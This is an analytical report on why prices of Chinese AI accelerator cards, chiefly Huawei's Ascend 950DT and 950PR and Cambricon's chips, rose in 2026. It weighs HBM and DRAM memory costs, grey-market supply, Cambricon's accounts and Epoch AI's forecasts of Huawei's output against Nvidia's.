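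Faulty packages lower the requirement further. For earlier Ascend chips, Epoch AI assumed that one package in five fails, wasting its memory. At that rate, Huawei has to buy 180 GB of memory for each working 144 GB card. The extra cost per gigabyte bought would then be $34 to $69 without a markup, or $16 to $31 with the 55% margin.

But in the calculation with a margin, much of the increase still depends on demand. If the price rises by $6,200 and costs rise by $2,800, the other $3,400 is extra gross profit. Huawei can add that much only if customers will accept it.

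### What HBM costs

The best indication of grey-market prices is still the phrase "several times". Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte in its smuggling calculations, which it calls very conservative. That is less than the $17–18 Fubon estimated for legally bought HBM3E, and smugglers have little reason to sell below the legal price.

The next table shows what all the memory on a 950DT would cost at various prices, before any packaging losses. It uses three and five as possible values for "several".

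| Price per GB | 96 GB card | 144 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| $15, Epoch AI's assumption | $1,440 | $2,160 |
| $17.50, legal HBM3E | $1,680 | $2,520 |
| $52.50, three times the legal price | $5,040 | $7,560 |
| $87.50, five times the legal price | $8,400 | $12,600 |

At legal prices, all the memory on a card costs much less than the smallest price increase Reuters reported. Even at three times the legal price, the memory on a 96 GB card costs less than $6,200. Passing on the extra memory cost without a markup therefore explains the increase only if grey-market prices were very high and had only recently reached that level.

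A markup makes the lower end of Reuters' range easier to explain. If the grey-market price rose from $35 to $52.50 in two months, or from twice the legal price to three times, the price of a 144 GB card would rise by $7,000, or about 23%, after allowing for packaging losses and a 55% margin. A 50% increase is harder to explain this way, because the grey-market price would have to rise from about $21 to $52.50, two and a half times its starting level, in two months.

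If Huawei pays grey-market prices for memory, Reuters' sources were probably right that memory is a large part of the cost of a 950DT. At a 55% margin, the July quotes imply a production cost of about $11,200 to $14,000. Memory would make up roughly a fifth of that at the legal price, and more than half at three times the legal price.

The timing does not fit the cost explanation well. South Korea's average export price for HBM had been rising since the spring, but it fell slightly in August, midway through the two months when Huawei's quotes rose rapidly. Grey-market HBM prices may not have followed the export price, because no annual contracts hold them steady. Traders who expected HBM to cost perhaps twice as much in 2027 could have raised their prices at once.

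It's also unclear how much of Huawei's memory comes from that market. Epoch AI expects three quarters of the 950DTs made in 2026 to use Chinese HBM. If Huawei sets one price from its average cost, and Chinese memory has not become more expensive, the grey-market price would have to rise by about $78 per gigabyte to raise the average by $19. The Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC, could also charge more, since Huawei has no legal foreign supplier. Huawei's costs would then rise because of their bargaining power as well as the price of smuggled memory.

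Expensive smuggled memory would also mean fewer 950DTs for customers to compete over. Epoch AI estimates the quantity of smuggled memory by dividing the unusually high revenue of two distributors of Samsung parts, which analysts suspect comes from smuggling, by $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. If the true price was $52.50 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to less than a third as much memory, and the 80,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects from smuggled HBM would fall to about 23,000.

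### Cards that use other memory

The 910C is the clearest test of whether memory costs explain the increase. In Epoch AI's model, the 910Cs made in 2026 use HBM that Huawei acquired before the year began, most of it stockpiled in 2024, so the worldwide surge in memory prices in 2026 did not affect what Huawei paid for it. The card's price still rose by about 20,000 yuan ($3,000), or 22%.

Other parts of the board may have become more expensive, and Huawei may have priced its old memory at replacement cost, as companies often do when they cannot easily restock. But the extra charged for that memory is then a gain on stock bought cheaply, and customers were willing to pay it. Liang reported on 28 August that no 910Cs were left to buy (*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026).

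The evidence from the 950PR is less clear. Its price rose by about the same amount, 20,000 yuan, or $23 for each of its 128 gigabytes. The card probably has no standard HBM, so an HBM shortage cannot directly explain the increase. But ordinary DRAM prices had also soared.

Phone makers' costs give a rough idea of how much memory prices could have contributed. The price they pay for 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of flash storage rose from about 500 to 2,200 yuan in a year, according to Channel Insider's *Huawei, Xiaomi and Honor Raise Phone Prices by Up to $150*. If DRAM accounted for the entire increase, its price rose by about 142 yuan per gigabyte. At that rate, the memory on a 950PR would cost about 18,000 yuan more, nearly the whole increase in the card's price.

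That is an upper limit, because flash became more expensive too. Hou cites Chinese reports that contract prices for DRAM were 340% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and those for flash were 320% higher. If DRAM accounted for half the increase in the cost of the set, the extra memory cost for a 950PR is about 9,000 yuan. To keep a 55% margin, a seller would have to raise the price by 20,000 yuan, which matches the reported rise.

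The match is partly coincidence, because the phone figures cover a year rather than eight months and Huawei may pay CXMT less than the world price. Still, memory costs could explain much of the 950PR's increase, even without any HBM on the card. The main evidence against this explanation is that The Information's sources attributed the 20% rise in April to bulk orders.

The price of a similar Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 6000, also suggests that demand was important. Epoch AI notes that it closely resembles the 950PR. Both can perform 2,000 trillion operations a second in a 4-bit format and read memory at 1.6 TB/s. The dealer in Huaqiangbei said in June that the Nvidia card had risen from about 60,000 yuan in March to 90,000. The 950PR started the year at about 60,000 yuan and passed 80,000 by September. The cards come from different companies and supply chains, so their similar prices suggest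 that buyers in China were paying for what a card could do, whatever it cost to make. But these are one dealer's prices, and the Nvidia card's memory may have become more expensive too.

If Guohai Securities is right about the memory in Cambricon's 690, the chip has more HBM than a 950DT, so a rise in HBM prices should add more to its cost. Its quotes rose by 20–30%, compared with 20–50% for the 950DT. That does not favour the cost explanation, but the 690 is a less useful test because the increases cannot be compared in money without a yuan price for it.

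### Cambricon's margins

Cambricon's accounts are more useful than Huawei's because Cambricon is listed and sells almost only AI chips. FintecDaily's *存货82亿、现金流降66%，寒武纪在赌产能* (2026) puts Cambricon's gross margin at 55.25% for the first half of 2026, before the reported price increases.

Suppose Cambricon raises the price of a card from 100 to 125. At its first-half margin, the card cost about 45 to make.

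- If the cost rises by 25 as well, the gross margin falls to 44%.
- If the cost rises in proportion to the price, the margin stays at 55%.
- If the cost does not change, the margin climbs to 64%.

Cambricon could also have left the price at 100 and, even with the extra 25 of cost, kept a gross margin of 30%. Huawei's Yu Chengdong said that phones would be sold at a loss without higher prices. An AI chipmaker with a 55% margin is under much less pressure, so higher memory costs would give it a reason to raise prices but would not force it to.

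The trend in profits shows no squeeze or windfall. Net margin, the share of revenue left after all expenses and tax, was about 35% in the first quarter, 42% in the second and 40% in the third. FintecDaily's growth rates imply a margin of about 36% in the first half of 2025, compared with 38.5% in the first half of 2026.

Net margin rose by only about two and a half percentage points, even though research spending fell by 7.1 points as a share of revenue because revenue grew much faster than the spending did. Other items must have offset nearly five points of that fall. Higher memory costs could be among them, but so could tax, which the company said had increased.

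An increase in memory costs would also take time to appear in the accounts. At the end of June, Cambricon held 8.25 billion yuan of inventory, 67% more than a year earlier. Its cost of sales in the first half was about 2.7 billion yuan, so at that pace the inventory would last around 18 months. Some of the parts in that inventory must predate the summer's price increases.

A higher gross margin in later results would therefore not prove that Cambricon was exploiting the shortage. If the company based its quotes on the current cost of memory while delivering cards built with older, cheaper parts, its margin would rise until those parts ran out. Its prepayments to suppliers grew by more than a billion yuan between March and June, to 2.9 billion, so it was already paying early to secure supplies.

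### How demand lets sellers pass on costs

Huawei could not make many more cards in 2026, whatever price it charged. When supply is fixed, the most a seller can charge depends on what customers are willing to pay, and more expensive memory does not make them willing to pay more. If Huawei had already been charging the most customers would pay, higher memory costs would only have reduced its profit.

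Higher costs could push up the price only if Huawei had been charging less than it could, and there are signs that it was. Tencent could not find enough chips in June, the 910C had sold out by late August, and RT en Español reports that Huawei was giving priority to leading Chinese technology companies. A supplier does not need to choose between customers if its price keeps orders in line with supply. Huawei had reasons to keep its price low, such as persuading Nvidia's customers to switch, and more expensive memory gave it an explanation for the increase that customers would find easier to accept.

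Card sales also suggest that costs alone did not push prices up, since prices and sales usually rise together only when demand is growing. If costs had been the only cause, customers should have bought fewer cards, as they did with phones. Instead, Huawei expected to ship nearly twice as many Ascends as in 2025, and its customers still wanted more.

Demand is a better explanation than memory costs for why Huawei could raise prices at all, and probably for the largest increases. Memory costs and an ordinary markup could produce a rise of about 20% on the 950DT. Memory costs alone could explain a rise of 50% or 60% only if grey-market memory prices rose extremely fast and Chinese memory makers raised theirs too.

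### What a buyer gets for the money

Before the new prices became known, Epoch AI compared the 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, with Nvidia's B300, at an assumed $40,000. The B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar in FP4, a 4-bit number format, and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The September quote makes the 950DT much worse value.

| Per $1,000 spent | 950DT at $20,000 | 950DT at $37,255 | B300 at $40,000 |
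|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 operations per second | 100 trillion | 54 trillion | 338 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 GB/s | 107 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

Nvidia's advantage in computing per dollar grows to about 6.3 times, and the 950DT now offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar. How much of the decline in value for money comes from the summer's price increase depends on the July quote. If the price rose by 20%, almost two thirds of the difference between $20,000 and $37,255 comes from Epoch AI's initial assumption being too low. If it rose by 50%, more than two thirds comes from the summer's increase. The 950DT's computing and bandwidth per dollar fell by 17% to 33% between July and September.

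RT en Español says the new price is similar to that of Nvidia's B200, an older chip in the same family as the B300. The B200 reads memory at 8 TB/s, twice as fast as the 950DT. Epoch AI does not expect any Ascend chip to come close to the B200's peak computing speed until the 970 arrives in late 2028.

Specifications probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform against Nvidia's, because Nvidia's software keeps a chip working more of the time. In tests cited by Epoch AI, changing the program used to run models raised one Nvidia system's output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip. Huawei's software is younger, so a buyer is likely to get less of the advertised speed, although nobody has published tests showing how much less.

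The 160,000 cards in DeepSeek's planned order would cost $6 billion at the September quote, of which $1 billion to $2 billion comes from the increase since July. At Epoch AI's earlier price, they would have cost $3.2 billion. Buying 80,000 B300s would also cost $3.2 billion and provide the same total memory bandwidth. Matching the cards' FP4 computing would take only about 24,000 B300s, which would cost a little under $1 billion.

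Bandwidth is the more relevant comparison, because DeepSeek wants the cards for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). By that measure, using Huawei's cards instead of Nvidia's would cost about $2.8 billion more at the quoted price and require powering and connecting twice as many cards.

### Why buyers may still pay

The B300's price is a poor guide to what a Chinese company will pay, because Chinese companies cannot legally buy the chip. Even Nvidia's older H200 was reaching China only in small numbers. A buyer had to buy a Huawei card, buy another Chinese card that was also becoming more expensive, buy through unofficial channels, or wait.

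Waiting also costs money, because a company that has built a data centre earns nothing from it until the chips arrive, and competitors may take its customers in the meantime. At the new price, a 950DT costs about $1.06 an hour when spread over four years of continuous use, before electricity and other expenses. The summer's increase accounts for 18 to 35 cents of that. Buying a card at the higher price is better than leaving the space empty if the card can earn more than its full hourly cost.

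Buyers also had little reason to expect supply to improve soon. In October Eric Xu said that Huawei was still far from meeting demand within China and urged its suppliers to produce more, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu). Companies plan data centres and training runs years ahead, according to the same article, so reliable supply is valuable in itself. A company allowed to import one batch of Nvidia chips cannot be sure that it will be able to buy the next.

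A 30% increase in the price of the cards raises the cost of a buyer's whole project by less than 30%, because the buyer also has to pay for servers, networking, buildings and the engineers who adapt its software. Huxiu calculates that the 950PR's price rise adds about 20 million yuan to the cost of a thousand cards.

Adapting models to Huawei's Ascend chips is becoming easier. On 30 September DeepSeek published software components for them, including one that lets developers use the same Python interface on Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware. Developers still have to tune and test a model on the new chips, but they have less code to rewrite. Every company that does this work has a reason to buy Ascends again, because switching suppliers would mean repeating much of it.

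## Results, new chips and Chinese-made memory, mid-September to December 2026

Huawei originally planned to launch the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), and the card was in use by then. In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom, a state-owned phone and internet company, started up a liquid-cooled cluster with room for 1,024 of them, ServerNews reports. Another cluster opened on 13 November in Shantou, a southern coastal city where China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore. IT之家's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用* (2026) names Huawei, China Telecom and a local company, Tianyima, as the partners.

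The Shantou cluster is the first group of 950DTs meant for "token export", in which a data centre in China processes requests from users abroad and sends back the answers. The city government announced it as a national first, but the Shanghai cluster had opened about two months earlier.

Neither opening shows what the card costs. The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), which at September's quote of 250,000 yuan would buy 4,000 cards if the partners spent nothing on cooling, networking or the building. ServerNews does not report how many cards the site has, so the price per card cannot be calculated from the total. At 250,000 yuan each, the two clusters would hold at most about 5,000 cards, less than 2% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Large internet companies rarely announce what they install, so many more cards may be in use.

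Huawei gave a much bigger number at its annual conference on 17 September, saying it had shipped more than 1,000 large AI systems to over 370 customers, according to Dunya News' *China's Huawei to launch two new AI chips in 2027* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Few of these systems can have used the new 950 chips. Huawei's current 950 system links 1,024 cards, so 1,000 such systems would need about as many cards as Epoch AI expected for both 950 chips in the whole year. Most of the systems shipped were probably the older CloudMatrix, which links 384 910C chips.

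Customers who could not buy cards were to have the option of renting them through Huawei's cloud. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives planned opening dates of 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere. Renting spares customers the purchase price, but the cards Huawei uses for its cloud reduce the number it can sell.

Demand was still growing. In September DeepSeek had no plans to train models on its 950DTs, but by 4 November it was reportedly planning to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend*. The new US rule on overseas data centres also encouraged demand for Chinese chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that losing remote access to foreign chips would hurt China's AI industry in the short term and speed up the development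 of Chinese alternatives, ServerNews reports.

### A bigger chip, three quarters early

At the same September conference, Huawei moved the launch of the 960DT, the 950DT's successor, from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first quarter of that year. It also moved a companion chip, the 960PR, up one quarter to the third quarter of 2027, though large deliveries can come well after a launch. David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the big systems built around the 960 would go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 with air cooling and in the fourth with liquid cooling.

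The earlier date matters for prices because of the memory the chip needs. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, twice the capacity and 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei could reach those figures in several ways, each using a different kind of HBM.

| Stacks on the chip | Capacity of each | Speed of each | Slowest standard generation that would do |
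|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 GB | 2.4 TB/s | none up to HBM4 |
| 6 | 48 GB | 1.6 TB/s | HBM4 |
| 8 | 36 GB | 1.2 TB/s | HBM3E |

Eight stacks of HBM3E seem most likely, since no Chinese company is known to make HBM4 in quantity. The stacks would have to be nearly as fast as the fastest existing HBM3E, and each would have the same capacity as a stack on the 144 GB version of the 950DT. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese factories can yet make stacks of that capacity in volume.

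While memory is scarce, the 960DT may not give Chinese buyers more computing in total, because it gets less out of each gigabyte of HBM than the 950DT. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, but the 960DT uses 288 GB of memory, enough for three 950DTs of the 96 GB version. Those three chips together offer 12 TB/s of bandwidth and 3,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 9.6 TB/s and about 2,000 trillion for one 960DT. The single 960DT does require assembling only one package instead of three, needs fewer connections between cards, and can hold a larger piece of a model.

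The 960DT will also be more exposed to the price of memory. At the $17.50 per gigabyte that permitted buyers were paying for HBM3E, its memory would cost about $5,000. A cautious reading of what Reuters' sources said about the grey market puts the price there at three times as much. The 960DT's memory would then cost about $15,000, twice as much as the memory on a 144 GB 950DT at the same price.

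The announcement gives some buyers a reason to wait, since a chip with twice the performance is due within months of the 950DT's launch. The 910C's price rose as its successor approached, although a coming replacement would normally push an older card's price down. Buyers who skip the 950DT also have to trust that Huawei can find twice as much memory for each 960DT as for a 950DT.

### What Cambricon had in its stores

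Cambricon's results for July to September were the first from a Chinese AI chipmaker to cover the months when quoted prices rose. Revenue was 3.53 billion yuan, up 104% from a year earlier, and net profit was 1.40 billion yuan, up 148%, according to the company's unaudited filing, 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026).

| Billion yuan | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4.94 | 11.66 |
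| Prepayments to suppliers | 0.74 | 3.04 |
| Notes payable (written promises to pay suppliers) | 0.35 | 4.97 |
| Other bills owed to suppliers | 0.77 | 1.83 |
| Payments received from customers in advance | under 0.01 | 0.14 |

Cambricon's inventory grew by 3.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, from 8.25 billion at the end of June. That was about as much as it had grown in the previous six months. If Cambricon kept its first-half gross margin, the goods it sold in the third quarter cost it about 1.6 billion yuan. At that pace, the September inventory would last about 22 months, up from 18 in June.

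Cambricon had no reason to hold nearly two years of stock unless it was preparing for far higher sales or protecting itself against parts becoming scarcer, more expensive or illegal to buy. It may well have been doing both. The figures also show that its suppliers were still delivering on a large scale despite the shortage.

It is less clear what they were delivering. The balance sheet gives a single figure of 11.66 billion yuan, which could include HBM, processor dies waiting for HBM, and finished cards awaiting delivery. A stock of HBM would help protect against a memory shortage, but if memory was the missing part, a growing stock of other parts would probably be a result of the shortage.

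Cambricon's inventory can't show what happened to prices either. Companies record stock at cost, so the total rises whether they buy more parts or pay more for each. The inventory was 2.36 times its level at the start of the year, but if the average part had become 50% more expensive, the quantity would have grown by only 57%.

Revenue has the same weakness, but it can be compared across quarters. Third-quarter revenue was about 18% higher than the average of the first two quarters. A price rise of 20–30% on every card would have increased revenue by more than that even if Cambricon had sold no more cards. Cambricon therefore probably sold most of its summer deliveries at older prices, unless it was selling fewer cards or a cheaper mix of them. That fits the Reuters report, in which the higher figures were quotes for the 690.

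Shipments and revenue give a rough check on what Cambricon's earlier cards sold for. The research firm IDC counts about 116,000 Cambricon cards shipped in China in 2025. The company's revenue for the first nine months of that year was 4.6 billion yuan, calculated from the growth rate in the filing. If nearly all of it came from cards, they sold for an average of at least 40,000 yuan, because some of the 116,000 must have shipped in the last quarter.

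Cambricon financed much of its stockpile with credit from suppliers. Inventory and prepayments grew by 9.0 billion yuan over the nine months, while notes and other bills owed to suppliers grew by 5.7 billion, equal to 63% of that increase. Most of the remainder could have come from profit. In one quarter, the company's operations used 84 million yuan of cash even though it reported a profit of 1.40 billion.

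Those debts total 6.8 billion yuan and are due within a year, but Cambricon held only 4.4 billion in cash and short-term investments. So it has to turn the parts into cards and sell them, with limited room to hold scarce stock back for a better price.

Cambricon's advance payments from customers were also small, at about 4% of one quarter's revenue. In a severe shortage, buyers often pay deposits to secure supply, as memory customers were doing with Micron. Cambricon's customers either had enough bargaining power to refuse or trusted that they would get their cards anyway.

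### Chinese HBM and the pull of ordinary DRAM

More Chinese-made HBM would help every chipmaker in the country. By autumn CXMT was reportedly making HBM3E on a small scale, and Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, were testing it. Customer tests show that samples are good enough to try, but give little evidence of whether a factory can make them by the million or how many it discards as defective.

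Epoch AI bases its forecast on estimates from SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the 2025 study by Patel and colleagues. SemiAnalysis puts CXMT's wafer starts for HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In its model, Epoch AI adds a further 10% for XMC.

The amount of working memory from each wafer matters as much as the number of wafers, and Epoch AI's figures imply very heavy losses. It expects Chinese HBM to equip 240,000 of the 96 GB cards in 2026, or 23 million GB in total. Divided by the number of wafers that Huawei's share of the supply would take, that is roughly 250 to 310 GB per wafer. A full wafer at the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 would hold about 1,400 GB before any losses. Some of the difference may come from CXMT's less dense circuits, but most of it must come from failed dies, failed stacks,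 and failed packages that contain good memory.

Such losses also mean that better yields could raise output quickly without new machines. Doubling the share of chips that work raises output as much as doubling the number of wafers, and new producers often improve fastest in their first years. Tracking only factory construction would miss this increase.

Moving wafers to HBM would cut into CXMT's sales of ordinary DRAM, which gives it a reason not to hurry. High DRAM prices helped lift its revenue to 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM, at the density of the DDR4 chip described earlier, would yield about 2,100 GB if four fifths of the dies worked. Given CXMT's implied production losses, HBM would have to sell for roughly five to eight times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM to earn the same revenue per wafer.

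Permitted buyers were paying far less than that. The calculation for early 2026 put HBM3E at about 1.9 times the price of server DRAM. But Huawei has no legal foreign supplier, and at three times the legal price, about what smugglers charge, HBM would cost nearly six times as much as ordinary DRAM. CXMT could then earn as much from HBM as from its normal business by charging Huawei a similar price. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that high prices for ordinary memory can keep Chinese HBM expensive too.

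High DRAM prices are less of an obstacle to the expansion itself. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM will take 8.6% of CXMT's wafers in 2026, 13.1% in 2027 and 20% in 2028. Those shares imply that total capacity grows from about 350,000 wafers a month to 500,000. Non-HBM output would still rise by about a quarter, from 320,000 wafers to 400,000, so CXMT could enter HBM without shrinking its profitable business. Good profits also help pay for the factories, but the boom weakens CXMT's reason to go faster than planned.

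### Foreign HBM, sold years ahead

SK Hynix has sold out its HBM through 2029, according to a November item in *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* from TechInsights, a chip teardown and industry analysis firm. The claim goes well beyond what Cantor heard in August, that memory makers had committed their supply for 2027. It is plausible, since memory makers had spent the year signing contracts of up to five years. But "sold out" can mean binding orders for fixed amounts or looser reservations, and the difference would matter a lot if demand for AI fell.

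Huawei could not legally buy this memory anyway, so the news affects it only through the grey market. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is based on sales of Samsung parts, so SK Hynix's orders would affect the smuggled supply only indirectly, by increasing demand for Samsung's HBM.

### How Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's output

Epoch AI's report is the most detailed public estimate of how many chips Huawei can make, and it treats HBM as the limit on Ascend production through 2028. It starts with CXMT's wafers and assumes Huawei gets 75% of the HBM made from them in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, because it expects other Chinese designers to want more. It also assumes Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM.

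The wafer figures are CXMT's monthly rates at the end of each year, and Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become a finished Ascend. The chips of 2026 therefore come from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was making far fewer than 30,000 a month. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give about four times too many wafers. The table follows the same steps and assumes that CXMT adds capacity evenly through each year.

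| Year the chips are finished | CXMT wafers behind them | Equivalent going to Huawei, with XMC |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 86,000–111,000 | 73,000–94,000 |
| 2027 | about 385,000 | about 310,000 |
| 2028 | about 725,000 | about 545,000 |

In the model, Huawei's supply of wafers rises six- or sevenfold in two years. Its supply of usable memory rises nearly twelvefold, to about 270 million gigabytes, judging by the cost Epoch AI gives for smuggling ten times that amount. Each wafer must therefore yield 1.5 to 2 times as much usable memory by 2028.

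That would be enough for about 930,000 960DT chips in 2028. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output that year at about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at nearly 100 million. Its main finding is therefore that, with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even at the extremes of its estimates, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

Huawei's HBM supply looks tight in 2027 despite the steep rise in wafers. If yields stayed where they were, Chinese factories would supply Huawei with about 75 to 97 million gigabytes that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was using about 86 million in 2026, most of it from a stockpile of foreign memory that was about to run out. The Chinese expansion would therefore do little more than replace that stockpile. Better yields or continued smuggling would allow some growth.

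### When memory stops being the main problem

Epoch AI expects that by 2028, memory will limit Huawei's output less than it does now, and the weakness of Huawei's chips will limit it more. To forecast this, it separates Nvidia's lead over Huawei into the difference in how much usable HBM each company has and the difference in how much computing power each builds per gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
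|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, it could have produced more than a third as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but only a ninth as much in 2028. Extra memory would still be useful to Huawei in 2028, but it would not bring the company nearly as close to Nvidia as it would have in 2026.

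The second row grows because Nvidia's factories can print about twice as many transistors in the same area, and because Nvidia may put less memory on each chip. Reports of the memory on its planned Rubin Ultra range from 1 TB down to 192 GB. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, one of the least certain numbers in the model. If each chip had more memory, Nvidia could make fewer chips from its memory supply, and the gap would narrow even if nothing changed at Huawei.

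Huawei could copy the idea and put less memory beside each processor. It would then need more logic dies for the same amount of HBM, and SMIC's output might become the limit. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend to use it is due in 2030.

For that year, Epoch AI offers only a scenario, in which Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above one existing estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make two years earlier. The calculation relies on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications.

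Even smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic memory supply in 2028 would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, or about $140 billion at three times the legal price of HBM3E.

### Reasons to expect more, or less

The 1% figure counts only cards with HBM, so it excludes the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's expected production in 2026. The 750,000 planned 950PRs are equivalent to about 380,000 H100s, or 43% of the total Epoch AI estimates for the year. If CXMT supplies their memory too, adding them to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM raises Huawei's output on Chinese memory from about 0.5% of Nvidia's output to 2.2%. Epoch AI finds no other chip like the 950PR in Huawei's published plans through 2029, but says a severe enough shortage could change those plans.

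Huawei's share of Chinese HBM could be lower than assumed in the model. Epoch AI bases a similar assumption about smuggled memory on Huawei's share of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. Huawei's share by number of cards is much smaller, at 49% in 2025, when IDC counts 812,000 Huawei cards among about 1.65 million from Chinese companies. T-Head, which unveiled a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, in September, shipped 265,000. If Huawei received half of CXMT's HBM in 2026 instead of three quarters, the number of 950DTs built with Chinese memory would fall from 240,000 to about 170,000. The memory Huawei didn't receive would still go into other Chinese chips, so buyers as a group would lose less than Huawei.

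IDC's count of 812,000 cards shipped in 2025 supports Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000, which was based on supplies of parts.

Eric Xu said in the autumn that Huawei's Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in China in both sales and market share. DIGITIMES reported in October that Nvidia's share of AI chips in Chinese data centres had fallen by about a third in the first half of the year. Both reports are consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 1%, which compares Huawei with Nvidia's output for the whole world, not just China.

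Prices depend on the home market. IDC puts total shipments of AI cards in China in 2025 at about 4 million, of which Nvidia supplied 2.2 million. Huawei's output was to grow by about 700,000 cards in 2026. If Nvidia's shipments fell by a third, as its share did, China lost about 730,000 cards, and Huawei's growth would have only about matched that loss. If Nvidia's shipments fell close to zero, as Jensen Huang's account in the spring implied, Huawei's growth would have replaced less than a third of them.
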